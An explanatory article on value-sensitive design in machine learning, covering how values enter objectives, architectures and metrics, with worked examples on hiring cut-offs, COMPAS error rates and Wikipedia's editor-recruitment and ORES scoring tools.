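# Value-sensitive design of machine-learning objectives, architectures and evaluation metrics

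## What value-sensitive design is, and where values enter a learning system

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking human values into account while a technology is still being designed. In machine learning, it concerns researchers' choices about what a system learns, how they build it and how they judge it, since each choice can favour some people's values over others'.

### Origins and the kinds of bias

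Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the psychologist Peter Kahn laid the groundwork for value-sensitive design in a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible computing. They analysed what kind of agency people and machines have, worked out the consequences for moral action and for a system's technical features, and called for evidence about people's moral psychology. In their book *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method's three-part procedure to that paper. The name dates from 1996, when Friedman used it as the title of a piece in the magazine *Interactions*. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the work. The laboratory's website, Value Sensitive Design, lists a second edition of the book, dated 2026.

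Also in 1996, Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems that machine-learning researchers later drew on. They defined a system as biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. Random faults and justified differences in treatment therefore do not count as bias.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by their source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes older than the system, and is usually unintentional. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, from algorithms written for a different context, or from attempts to quantify human qualities. Emergent bias appears only in use, when society's knowledge or values have changed or when the actual users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. Software that ranks job applicants could have all three. The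 records it learns from may carry the prejudices of past managers (pre-existing), a five-point score for "teamwork" may leave out most of what the word means (technical), and an employer that used to hire only graduates may start to hire school-leavers, whom the system wasn't designed to assess (emergent).

The distinction matters in practice because cleaning up the old records would do nothing about the five-point score or the school-leavers. In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) reported a concern that machine-learning fairness research had concentrated on pre-existing bias and neglected technical and emergent bias. They thought researchers often cited the VSD literature without taking up enough of it.

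### Values and the people who hold them

Friedman, Kahn and Borning defined a value in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006) as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. Friedman, Hendry and Borning later added "a focus on ethics and morality" to the working definition in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017). Friedman did not restrict the term to moral values because personal and conventional matters can become moral ones. For example, most people in Western societies regard wearing a bathrobe as a personal choice, but many would see a bathrobe at a dignitary's funeral as a sign of disrespect.

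Some moral philosophers find this definition underspecified, while scholars who stress the differences between cultures and communities suspect that it assumes too much is universal. Friedman and Hendry call both complaints understandable and leave each project to state which ethical outlook it works from. Friedman and colleagues do insist that values are not facts, so a description of how people behave cannot by itself settle what a system ought to do. This matters in practice for machine learning, where records of what people did are often the easiest data to collect.

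VSD divides stakeholders, the people who hold the relevant values, into two classes. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system but rarely or never use it. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues studied whether a large screen showing live video of a fountain and plaza could replace an office window. The office worker was the direct stakeholder, and the people crossing the plaza, who appeared on the screen without their knowledge, were indirect stakeholders. Once the researchers noticed the people in the plaza, they surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. By including them, the researchers learned that more women than men expressed concern about their privacy, whether one person or millions would see the images.

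A design that does more for the worker's well-being may do less for the passer-by's privacy, or the reverse. VSD researchers call this a value tension. Such tensions can arise within one person, between people, or between whole societies, and they can shift without anyone intending it. Friedman and Hendry give the example of campaign donations in the United States. The records have long been public, but reading them used to require a trip to a government office, and that inconvenience gave donors some privacy. Donors lost that privacy when officials put the records online, which upset the old balance between transparency and privacy.

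In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues distinguish between the designers' personal values, the values a project explicitly undertakes to support, and the values of its stakeholders. Their example is UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow over twenty years or more, which planners and residents could use to compare policies. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed itself to treating economic development as fairly as environmental protection. Stakeholders wanted, among other things, walkable neighbourhoods, affordable housing, property rights and room for business. Because the designers' sympathies differed from the project's commitments, the team scheduled periodic design reviews to check that the project was following its commitments.

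### The three investigations

VSD uses conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Conceptual work identifies the stakeholders and defines the values involved. Empirical work uses interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to learn how people understand their values and what they do when two of them conflict. Technical work examines how an existing design helps or hinders a value, or builds a new one that supports it.

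An early project on web cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a returning browser, shows how the three kinds of investigation fit together. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the concept of informed consent. Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they broke it into five criteria: disclosure of likely harms and benefits, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or decline. In the technical investigation, they assessed how well Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer met those criteria between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved in some respects, but by default they still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as they had in 1995, and neither explained what harm or benefit a given cookie might bring.

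The team then redesigned the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, red if it came from a third party and green otherwise, and clicking on an entry opened the controls for that cookie. The empirical part consisted of trying the design out on users during development. After these trials, the researchers returned to the conceptual work and added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent grow numb and start to answer by rote. Friedman and colleagues use the case to show that the investigations are iterative. A browser that interrupted its user at every page could have satisfied the original five criteria, and only the trials revealed that this would have defeated the purpose. A machine-learning team working the same way would have to be willing to reopen its definition of the value after seeing what the trained model does.

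### Objective, architecture and metric

It is harder to see where a designer's values enter a learning system than where they enter a browser, because a learning system acquires much of its behaviour from examples, while a browser does what its programmers wrote.

Suppose a company wants software that hides abusive comments on an online forum. It gathers a large number of comments and pays people to mark each one as abusive (1) or acceptable (0). This mark is the label. The model is a mathematical function, f, with many adjustable numbers inside it. It receives a comment, x, and returns a prediction, f(x), which the computer compares with the label, y. A formula called the loss, written ℓ, gives a large value when the two are far apart and a small one when they agree. Training consists of adjusting the numbers inside f, over and over, so that the average loss across all n comments goes down:

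L = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

L is the objective, the quantity that training minimizes, or maximizes if designers use a reward instead of a loss. In this simple set-up, the company can specify what it wants from the model only through L.

The company cares about abuse, but the label y records only which box a paid stranger ticked after reading a set of instructions. The label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company cares about, as clicks are for a reader's satisfaction. The instructions might ask whether the comment would hurt the person it addresses, whether it breaks the forum's rules, or whether most readers would dislike it. Each wording produces different labels, and so a model that protects different people. Simon and colleagues, following the legal and technical analysis of Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, list this choice of target as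 one of the ways bias enters a machine-learning system. Averaging errors over all comments is another choice. If 20 of every 1,000 comments come from speakers of a minority dialect, a model that misjudges all 20 raises its error rate by only two percentage points, so correcting those errors would do little to improve the training objective.

Architecture is the way a learning system is divided into parts, together with what each part receives as input. The hidden choice here is what to include in the input, x. If x contains only the words of the comment, the model has to return the same answer for the same words, whoever wrote them and wherever they appeared. For example, patients on a cancer forum may share a bleak joke about dying with affection, while a stranger may send the same joke to a bereaved parent. If annotators who could see the setting marked the joke acceptable in 70 cases and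 abusive in 30, a model that receives only the text and is trained to minimise squared error does best by giving it a 0.3 probability of being abusive every time. Whatever cut-off the company then picks, the joke is either allowed everywhere or hidden everywhere. Researchers call this flattening, the replacement of norms that differ between groups or settings by one norm for all (a norm being a rule about what is acceptable or required in a given setting). Training on more comments of the same kind would not help, because the input would still lack the information that separates the cases. Adding information about who is speaking would help, but it means collecting data about the speakers, some of whom would rather keep it private.

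UrbanSim's designers faced a comparable problem. Some residents cared a great deal about walking, but to represent it at all, the simulation needed a finer spatial grid than car traffic required. With a coarse grid, nobody could have used it to study walkable streets. *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods*, from Friedman's laboratory at the University of Washington, makes the general point that decisions at the lower levels of a system constrain what anyone can build on top.

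After training, developers judge the model by an evaluation metric, a number usually computed on examples not used in training. A well-known dispute over such metrics began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. They reported that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the software's predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

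Both statements can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, that 50 people in each group will reoffend, and that the software judges 80 people in each group correctly. In the first group, it makes 15 false alarms and misses 5 reoffenders. In the second, it makes 5 false alarms and misses 15 reoffenders. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, but among people who would not have reoffended, the software wrongly marks 30% of the first group as dangerous and 10% of the second. Anyone who reports only accuracy has chosen to count a false alarm and a miss equally. The judge, who is the direct stakeholder, might accept that choice. A defendant kept in jail by a false alarm and the victim of a missed reoffender are indirect stakeholders, and they have reason to reject equal weighting and to disagree about which error is worse.

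There is also no single obvious replacement. Simon and colleagues cite a 2018 count of more than twenty notions of fairness in AI research. Instead of settling on a single number, UrbanSim's designers offered a large collection of indicators, such as the acres of countryside lost to building each year or the degree of poverty segregation, and stakeholders picked the ones relevant to their own values. That works for comparing city plans, but a training run still needs an objective that someone has to choose.

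### Five views of how values should enter

Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, described two general ways to give a system values, encoding them directly or having the system learn them from human choices. They proposed to complement both by involving stakeholders through stories that the stakeholders complete themselves. A broader division into five views also covers the treatment of groups and settings.

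Before training begins, a team should name the values and who holds them, then work down to norms and design requirements, for example with a chart called a value hierarchy. The people whom an algorithm will affect should help design it, as they do in Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design. Developers should gather judgements from many people and learn one objective from them, commonly through a reward model, which scores outputs and whose scores are then used to train another model. A model should also preserve the differences between groups, so that it can represent the values of several groups rather than one combined set. Because what a system should do depends on the setting and on the roles of the people in it, designers should attach norms to specific settings and roles.

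## Naming the values and whose they are before training begins

A team that never discusses whose interests its model will favour still makes that choice, often by leaving a setting at its default, and the case for naming values before training starts there. Friedman and Hendry, like the Delft philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Jeroen van den Hoven, want designers to identify stakeholders and their values early in a project. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) reports that most scholars in the field agree, because the harms tend to be specific to one technology and setting. Often no regulation covers these harms, and nobody anticipates them without looking for them.

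*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes a gap between engineers and ethicists. Engineers build technical remedies for discrimination without studying the people and institutions involved, while ethicists call for fairness and transparency, often without explaining what engineers should do. Writing down the reasons that lead from each value to a design specification would connect the two. Stakeholders who object to a design could then point to the step they reject. If no available design satisfies an important norm, the team could trace which right would suffer and decide not to use AI there. This would hold AI to such norms in the way regulators hold cars and aircraft to safety standards.

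The best reason to name the values, and whose they are, before training is probably that the team can still decide against building the system. Once it has paid for a working model, it has little incentive to conclude that the model shouldn't exist.

There is also an engineering argument for naming values before training. In the Delft master's thesis *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*, Lazo (2020) blames the biased behaviour of automated decision systems on developers who never specified what fair behaviour would be. Without a specification, a tester who finds that a loan system rejects more women than men can't tell whether the system is faulty or working as intended.

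### From value to norm to requirement

Van de Poel's value hierarchy is a chart with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Aizenberg and van den Hoven use privacy as an example. The stakeholders first decide what privacy requires in the particular system. They might settle on three norms: people should give informed consent before anyone processes their data, the data should stay confidential, and people should be able to have it erased. The team then turns each norm into requirements an engineer can build. These could include an opt-in for consent, so that the system processes nothing until the person actively agrees, and homomorphic encryption for confidentiality, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

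Each item in the chart exists for the sake of the one above it, so the opt-in exists for the sake of consent, and consent for the sake of privacy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven distinguish four meanings of "for the sake of". The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that makes it possible, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Stakeholders can then argue about whether, for example, a right to erasure is a means to privacy in their case.

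Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the upper ones. In lecture slides hosted by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in one context. Both are judgements, and people can disagree about either. Someone who thinks of privacy as control over one's data may be content with a good erase button, whereas someone who thinks of it as being left alone will want the system to collect less. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, warn that people often overlook how much the design requirements depend on the designers' conception of a value.

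*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, 2022) breaks values down into norms using the relation "X counts as Y in context Z", which makes the role of context easier to see. Ticking a box (X) may count as informed consent (Y) when someone signs up for a shop's newsletter (Z). If an employer makes job applicants tick the same box before it will read their applications, anyone who refuses loses the chance of a job. The tick is then hardly voluntary, which was one of Friedman's criteria for consent in the browser project. A developer who copied the newsletter's opt-in into the job application would have met the requirement without protecting the value.

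Each norm in RAIN (Responsible AI Norms) connects a value v, a stakeholder s and a system feature f. Brännström and colleagues write this as v ∧ s ∧ f, where ∧ means "and". For example, a system that handles personal data (f) from its end users (s) raises a question of data governance (v). A system that doesn't handle personal data doesn't trigger the norm. An assessor starts with the problems that an existing policy mentions, then checks every combination of value, stakeholder and feature for problems the policy missed. Within each category the system receives its worst score, so a company can't offset a serious failing with good scores on minor ones.

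Brännström and colleagues want other teams to reuse these norms, because a fresh analysis for every application takes expertise that many organisations lack. Reuse works only if the list of features covers the differences between contexts. The employer's tick-box would pass under a list that included "collects personal data" but not "the person cannot realistically refuse".

The charts can also contain more detail than people use. Lazo divided fairness in automated decisions into four dimensions and then into 36 norms. Twelve participants tried a prototype of the method on a hypothetical loan system and wrote an average of 3.75 requirements. They found it useful, especially for reflecting on fairness, but with so few requirements, each design probably left out most of the 36 norms.

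### A cut-off for job applicants

The lowest level of a value hierarchy can be a single number in a program. Suppose an employer screens applications with a model that outputs p, the probability that an applicant is suitable. The employer accepts the applicant for the next round or rejects them, and either decision can be wrong. Let c_FP measure how bad a wrong acceptance (a false positive) is, and c_FN how bad a wrong rejection (a false negative) is.

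The applicant is unsuitable with probability 1 − p, so accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Rejecting has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Accepting costs no more than rejecting when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and rearranging this gives the rule

accept when p ≥ t, where t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The cut-off t depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. An employer who counts both errors equally gets t = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Applicants who count a wrong rejection as four times as bad as a wrong acceptance get t = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. An applicant with p = 0.35 is rejected under the employer's cut-off but accepted under the applicants', although the model, its training data and its estimate are the same in both cases.

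The two sides disagree because they weight the errors differently, not because either has made a mistake. If the estimates are accurate, then of 100 applicants with p = 0.35, 35 are suitable and 65 are not. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects all 100, 35 of them wrongly, while a cut-off of 0.2 accepts all 100, 65 of them wrongly. Rejecting everyone is better by the employer's count, which weights both errors equally (35 against 65), but much worse by the applicants' count, which weights a wrong rejection four times as heavily as a wrong acceptance (140 against 65). Common classification software applies a cut-off of 0.5 unless the programmer changes it, so an employer can adopt equal weights without having thought about them.

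A written statement of whose values the system serves would put this on record. For the two cut-offs, it might look like this:

| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The value | Efficient hiring | A fair chance of work |
| Who holds it | The employer | The applicants |
| Who bears a wrong acceptance | The employer, and colleagues who cover the work | The same people |
| Who bears a wrong rejection | The applicant, and the employer, who loses a good worker without knowing it | The same people |
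| Whom the team did not ask | Applicants, future colleagues, customers | Future colleagues, customers |

The table shows that each side gives most weight to the error that hurts it most, and that neither has consulted the colleagues. An outsider who sees only "t = 0.5" in a configuration file couldn't know either of these things. The table doesn't show that either cut-off is right.

The right cut-off also depends on what happens to the applicants who pass. A cut-off of 0.2 may count as a fair chance when the next step is a one-hour interview, since a wrong acceptance wastes an hour. It would be reckless if the airline let everyone who passed start flying immediately, because wrong acceptances would endanger passengers.

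The formula assumes that p is accurate and that the employer has room for everyone above the cut-off. If the employer has ten places and takes the ten highest scorers, changing t may have no effect, and the important choices lie in how the model ranks people and what "suitable" meant to whoever labelled the old records. Aizenberg and van den Hoven regard job performance as a contestable idea that an algorithm turns into a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Employees who can't challenge the result have to adapt to the algorithm's version of a good employee. The employer could also build the two costs into training by weighting the loss, though this can backfire.

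### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Value-based engineering, which Spiekermann developed in Vienna, is a procedure companies can use to find the people and values that belong in such a record. In 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) began work on a standard along the same lines, and Spiekermann wrote the first drafts. The IEEE published it in 2021 as IEEE 7000, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use value-based engineering to improve its web portal.

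Value-based engineering prescribes steps rather than a list of values. A company describes its system and the outside services the system depends on, then brings in representatives of direct and indirect stakeholders to answer three questions, each from a different ethical theory. What good and bad consequences could the system have for everyone it affects (utilitarianism)? What would widespread use do to people's character (virtue ethics)? Which of the values at stake does each person consider important enough to want protected by a universal law (duty ethics)? A specialist groups the answers, the company's leaders rank the groups, and engineers derive requirements from them.

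Spiekermann and Winkler tried the procedure on a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. The business plan named 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The stakeholder representatives came up with 467 possible effects on values, 253 good and 214 bad.

The increase from 12 to 467 overstates the gain, because many of the 467 were the same concern under different names. Control over health data, data security and anonymity towards the doctor, for instance, all belonged under privacy. After several days of sorting, the specialist had 14 groups, which is a fairer number to compare with the 12. The additions mattered more for their content than their number. Stakeholders worried that doctors who rate one another would become competitive and dishonest, and that patients would lie on video to get a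 quick sick note. The business plan's 12 values were what Spiekermann and Winkler call "mainstream", and the question about character produced the most original additions.

The chief executive put equality first, on the grounds that good specialists should not be a privilege of the rich. That value could lead to a requirement that the doctor's screen not show whether a patient has insurance. This example covers the complete path from value to requirement in a real company. Only observing the service in use could show whether poorer patients would then get equal care.

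### When training changes the values

Van de Poel distinguishes intended values, which designers aim for, from realised values, which people actually get when the system is in use. Embodied values lie between the two. A system embodies a value if its designers built it for that value and if, because of that design, proper use of the system promotes or respects the value. A sea dike embodies safety, but a bread knife doesn't embody killing, even though it can kill, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

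He thinks neither intentions nor results are enough to judge a design. Designers who intend safety can still build something dangerous, and a single fatal crash doesn't prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, since someone may have misused the car or the circumstances may have been very unusual.

The distinction helps a team decide what to fix. Suppose the employer sets the cut-off at 0.2 to give applicants a fair chance. If recruiters ignore everyone below 0.5, the design may be sound and the employer should change how people use it. If the model gives suitable applicants from one region scores near zero, the cut-off can't help them, so the system never embodied the value and needs a redesign. And if the generous cut-off gives colleagues too many interviews, the employer may have to add a manageable workload to its values.

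A learning system can lose the values designed into it as it learns, whereas designers can expect a dike to keep its embodied value unless the structure decays. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, illustrate this with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to select declarations for inspection. To avoid bias, the office removes ethnicity from the inputs, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It also checks that the training data are representative and that the network isn't reproducing the prejudices of experienced inspectors. If the network then goes on learning from which inspections uncovered fraud, it may still come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and that nobody can find by examining the network.

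Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent and opaque, and say that a system can "disembody" the values its designers put in. In a later chapter, *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel claims more broadly that AI systems are harder to control than older technologies and more prone to unintended consequences.

Umbrello and van de Poel propose filling the middle level of VSD's value hierarchy with seven norms from earlier work on "AI for social good", such as testing a system in small steps before full release and tailoring explanations to their recipients. They also propose separating the values a design should promote from those it must respect. They draw the values to promote from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the values to respect from lists such as the European Union's, which names autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

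Mathematically, a promoted value usually becomes a criterion, something to achieve as far as possible, while a respected value becomes a constraint that every acceptable design has to meet. The employer might look for the model that finds the most suitable people (criterion) among those that wrongly reject no more than 10% of the suitable applicants in any group (constraint). Somebody would still have to justify the 10% limit. The constraint would rule out a model that found more suitable people but rejected 30% of the suitable applicants over fifty, whereas that model might have been chosen if the two values had been combined in a weighted sum.

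Umbrello and van de Poel's remaining change is to continue VSD for as long as the system is in use, with monitoring and redesign. They illustrate it with a 2020 German app that let people donate health data from their smartwatches to help track COVID-19. Engineers could protect privacy to some extent with pseudonyms and automatic deletion. But they couldn't find out through technical choices whether employers would start requiring staff to use such an app, or whether users would feel safe and stop keeping their distance, as Dutch scientists feared with contact tracing. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. They applied their method only after the app's release, so the case illustrates the procedure but can't show that it would have prevented any harm.

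Some errors are harder to monitor than others. An employer soon notices when a model wrongly accepts an applicant, but a wrongly rejected applicant never gets the chance to prove the model wrong. To count wrongful rejections, the employer would have to accept some applicants below the cut-off. It is unlikely to do this unless someone wrote down at the start that wrongful rejections matter.

### Values and mere preferences

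Applicants want a lower cut-off and the employer wants a higher one. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that VSD has no method for telling "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims" in cases like this. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) develop this argument in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, saying that a team commits the naturalistic fallacy if it treats the values people report in interviews as the ones they should hold. The same problem arises when two values conflict, because the number of people on each side doesn't settle which value deserves priority. Designers who decide anyway rely on their own moral views, often without disclosing them.

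Friedman's definition of a value is broad enough to include morning tea. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* criticises the definition for allowing examples of this kind and suggests that a project should begin by identifying which values are moral. Other values, such as user satisfaction, would then count only as factors in a trade-off.

Jacobs and Huldtgren want each team to adopt an explicit ethical theory. They favour mid-level principles such as respect for autonomy, which a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept for different reasons and which a team can then specify for its own field. They prefer these to grand theories, because a principle such as "maximise utility" is too abstract to guide a designer's choices, and to reasoning from case to case, because that still requires a principle for judging which cases are alike. Their candidates include the four principles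 of biomedical ethics and the capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be.

VSD's defenders have answered in several ways. Friedman and Hendry leave the choice of ethical outlook to each project, which lets people of different convictions use the method but does not help a team whose members disagree. Spiekermann and Winkler accept Manders-Huits's criticism and respond with the three questions of value-based engineering. Because those questions come from the Western canon, they add a fourth from the philosophy of the region where the company will sell the system. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, found that different moral theories lead people to see different aspects of a technology, and they recommend using several.

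Using several theories will produce a longer list of considerations, but Manders-Huits also asked how to choose among them. To answer this, Spiekermann and Winkler turn to the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and have a natural order, with more enduring values above less enduring ones. Readers who doubt that this order exists still need a way to choose among the considerations.

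Other work builds a single theory into the method. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* and *Refining Value Sensitive Design* both draw on the capability approach. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) draws on virtue ethics, using the principles of Catholic Social Teaching to identify seven design patterns for social media. The 24 technology researchers and practitioners interviewed for the paper mostly agreed that the patterns expressed the intended virtues. A team can therefore derive designs from a moral tradition, but the interviewees' agreement doesn't establish that these virtues should govern everyone's social media. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) still names the objection as VSD's main limitation.

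In the hiring case, an ethical theory would settle some of the questions about values. If the employer wanted to reject applicants with a foreign accent because customers dislike it, that would be, under a principle of equal respect, a preference the design need not serve. The same principle would support the applicants' view that losing a job one deserved is a serious matter. It would not determine whether that loss is two, four or ten times as bad as a wrong acceptance, and the cut-off would be 0.33, 0.2 or 0.09 depending on which ratio the employer picks. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people who share mid-level principles can still weigh them very differently in a particular case.

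## Building the algorithm with the community it affects

When an ethical theory does not settle how to weigh one error against another, as in the hiring case, the applicants may have a view. Researchers who build algorithms with the people affected want to consult them early, while the team is still deciding what the system should predict.

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) object to how machine-learning projects usually start. A team picks one thing to predict, such as whether a new employee will stay in the job, and fits a model to past cases. A single target seldom covers everything people care about in a decision. Because past cases record what people used to do, a model that reproduces them also repeats old mistakes and doesn't account for how people would like things to change.

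Wikipedia had already run into the problem of optimizing for a single target. Its volunteers built tools that find bad edits and undo ("revert") them within seconds. The tools were good at removing vandalism, but despite Wikipedia's policy "don't bite the newcomers", they also reverted the clumsy first edits of well-meaning beginners, many of whom left. The tools did not measure whether beginners stayed. Having community members build the tools was evidently not enough to prevent this. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020), a paper on a later system for scoring edits, reports that almost all the early tools were by or for "vandal fighters". Tools for people who mentored beginners came much later.

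### Recruiting editors for Wikipedia

Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design has five steps: the team studies the stakeholders, builds prototypes, decides with the community how to try them, revises them in use, and evaluates the result. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on WikiProjects, volunteer groups that each look after one subject, such as medicine or military history. The number of projects had peaked at about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active. The researchers wanted to suggest new members for the organisers to invite.

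Fifty-nine members of 17 Wikipedia projects answered questions posted on the discussion pages of 23 active projects. Organisers mostly wanted editors with some experience, but Wikipedia as a whole had at least as much reason to want beginners, because it was losing them too quickly. Organisers also judged candidates' fit by their interest in the topic, but earlier research on over a thousand projects had found that newcomers with personal ties to members did well too. Organisers wanted to send the invitations themselves, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

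For the views of newcomers, the team relied on earlier research and did not run a survey. This probably mattered later.

To choose among designs, the team removed any option that some stakeholders strongly opposed, which ruled out fully automatic invitations. It gave prominence to options that some people liked and nobody strongly opposed. VSD researchers call this method "value dams and flows", where a dam is a strong objection and a flow is a feature that attracts people. A dam works like a veto, so a satisfied majority can't outvote a few people whom the design would hurt badly. But the method can miss objections from people who weren't consulted, and in a bitter dispute every option might draw a strong objection.

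Where preferences merely differed, the team ran several designs in parallel. Four algorithms ranked the candidates, two by interest and two by relationships:

| Algorithm | What it ranks by | Average rating of fit (1 to 5) | Candidates invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Category-based | Similarity of topics across 12 broad categories | 2.36 | 16% |
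| Bonds-based | Edits to the discussion pages of current members | 2.33 | 22% |
| Co-edit-based | Overlap with the articles that members edited | 2.76 | 28% |

The co-edit algorithm divides the number of articles two people have both edited by the product of the square roots of the total number each has edited. If a candidate has edited 25 articles, a member has edited 100, and they share 10, their similarity is 10 / (5 × 10) = 0.2. Without the division, a member who had edited almost every article would look similar to everyone.

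Experienced candidates have more edits to count, so they could easily have filled the whole list. The team therefore ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) and experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits) separately. This built the community's interest in beginners into the system, so it didn't depend on organisers sharing that interest.

Organisers volunteered and received four batches of names over six months. The first batch included people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team added a filter. The team also rewrote the explanations attached to each name, which had summarised research findings and meant little to organisers. It withdrew two algorithms whose logic confused people, but later restored one of them, the category-based algorithm, with a clearer explanation.

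### Equal invitations, unequal benefit

Machine-learning teams often stop at accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also asked whether stakeholders accepted the tool and what impact it had on the community.

Organisers seemed to accept the tool well. Sixteen organisers from 18 projects used it, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations, and their comments were favourable. Ten others signed up but did not become active users.

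The team measured accuracy by the organisers' ratings and invitations. The rule-based algorithm did best on both measures, but it also came closest to what organisers already believed about fit. Some organisers had dismissed personal ties as a sign of interest before seeing any recommendations, so their low ratings of the bonds-based algorithm don't show that its candidates would have made poor members.

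Organisers invited 34% of the experienced candidates and 32% of the beginners. These percentages apparently cover only the candidates whom organisers had rated, since a hundred invitations from 385 recommendations is 26%. By this measure, the separate rankings gave beginners about the same chance as experienced candidates.

The results of the impact experiment were less encouraging. For each editor, the team divided the number of edits to the project's articles in the week after the invitation by the number in the week before. This ratio averaged 0.38 for suitable experienced newcomers whom nobody contacted, a 62% fall in activity, and 0.81 for those whom an organiser invited. Among beginners, it averaged 0.18 without contact and 0.19 with an invitation. The difference of 0.01 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.19).

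So beginners got their fair share of invitations but no measurable benefit from them. The value at stake for Wikipedia as a whole was keeping beginners, and there was no clear evidence that the tool helped do that. An evaluation that measured only invitation rates would have missed this.

The gain among experienced newcomers is also less certain than it looks, because organisers could inspect candidates' histories before deciding whom to invite and may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. Editors chosen at random to receive a standard invitation from a researcher did no better than those left alone, but that group was small and its wide confidence interval does not rule out a moderate effect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem and propose a better test, in which organisers would name everyone they wanted to invite and researchers would then vary who received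 what kind of invitation, if any. The invited editors' activity elsewhere on Wikipedia did not fall significantly.

As for the beginners, the most likely explanation is that they were too new to make use of an invitation. One replied that he or she couldn't find the project's page. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending beginners to a help forum first. Interviewing a few beginners before anyone wrote code might have turned up the same idea.

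### One score, different uses

ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, began scoring Wikipedia edits in 2015, and volunteers build their own tools on its scores. In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people about ORES, including Wikimedia Foundation staff, outside researchers, tool developers and editors. One interviewee, Aaron Halfaker, created ORES and co-authored the paper, but he did not help analyse the interviews.

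The interviewees shared five values. They wanted algorithms to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave the final judgement to humans, support different people's ways of working, encourage positive engagement with diverse groups of editors, and help establish whether people and algorithms deserve trust. The researchers were surprised to find no obvious conflicts between stakeholder groups. That finding deserves some caution because, of the seven people interviewed as editors, one had made about 300 edits and the rest roughly 1,000 or more, so the people whom quality control drives away were barely represented.

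The values conflicted. Halfaker decided that ORES should judge an edit by its content and not by the warnings its author had received, which he called "rap sheets". He estimated that this almost doubled the number of edits reviewers had to check. Few discussions of values in machine learning quantify a trade-off so definitely. Even so, the model still used an editor's registration status and experience, so it could still disadvantage beginners.

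Whether the scores supported human judgement or bypassed it depended on how people used them. Editors who review flagged edits themselves would rather have too many flags than too few, since they can ignore a false alarm. On Spanish Wikipedia, a developer connected the scores to Patrobot, a program that reverted edits automatically. At its default setting, only about 25% of the edits that the model flagged were damaging, so most of the edits Patrobot reverted were fine. It ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off.

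Smith and colleagues propose that communities choose a model by stating what they want from it. They might ask for the model that wrongly flags the fewest good edits by newcomers, with an overall error below 10%. ORES was already suited to this, because it never had a single standard of quality. Halfaker and Geiger counted 110 models for 44 languages by 2020, and volunteers could choose the training data and request new models.

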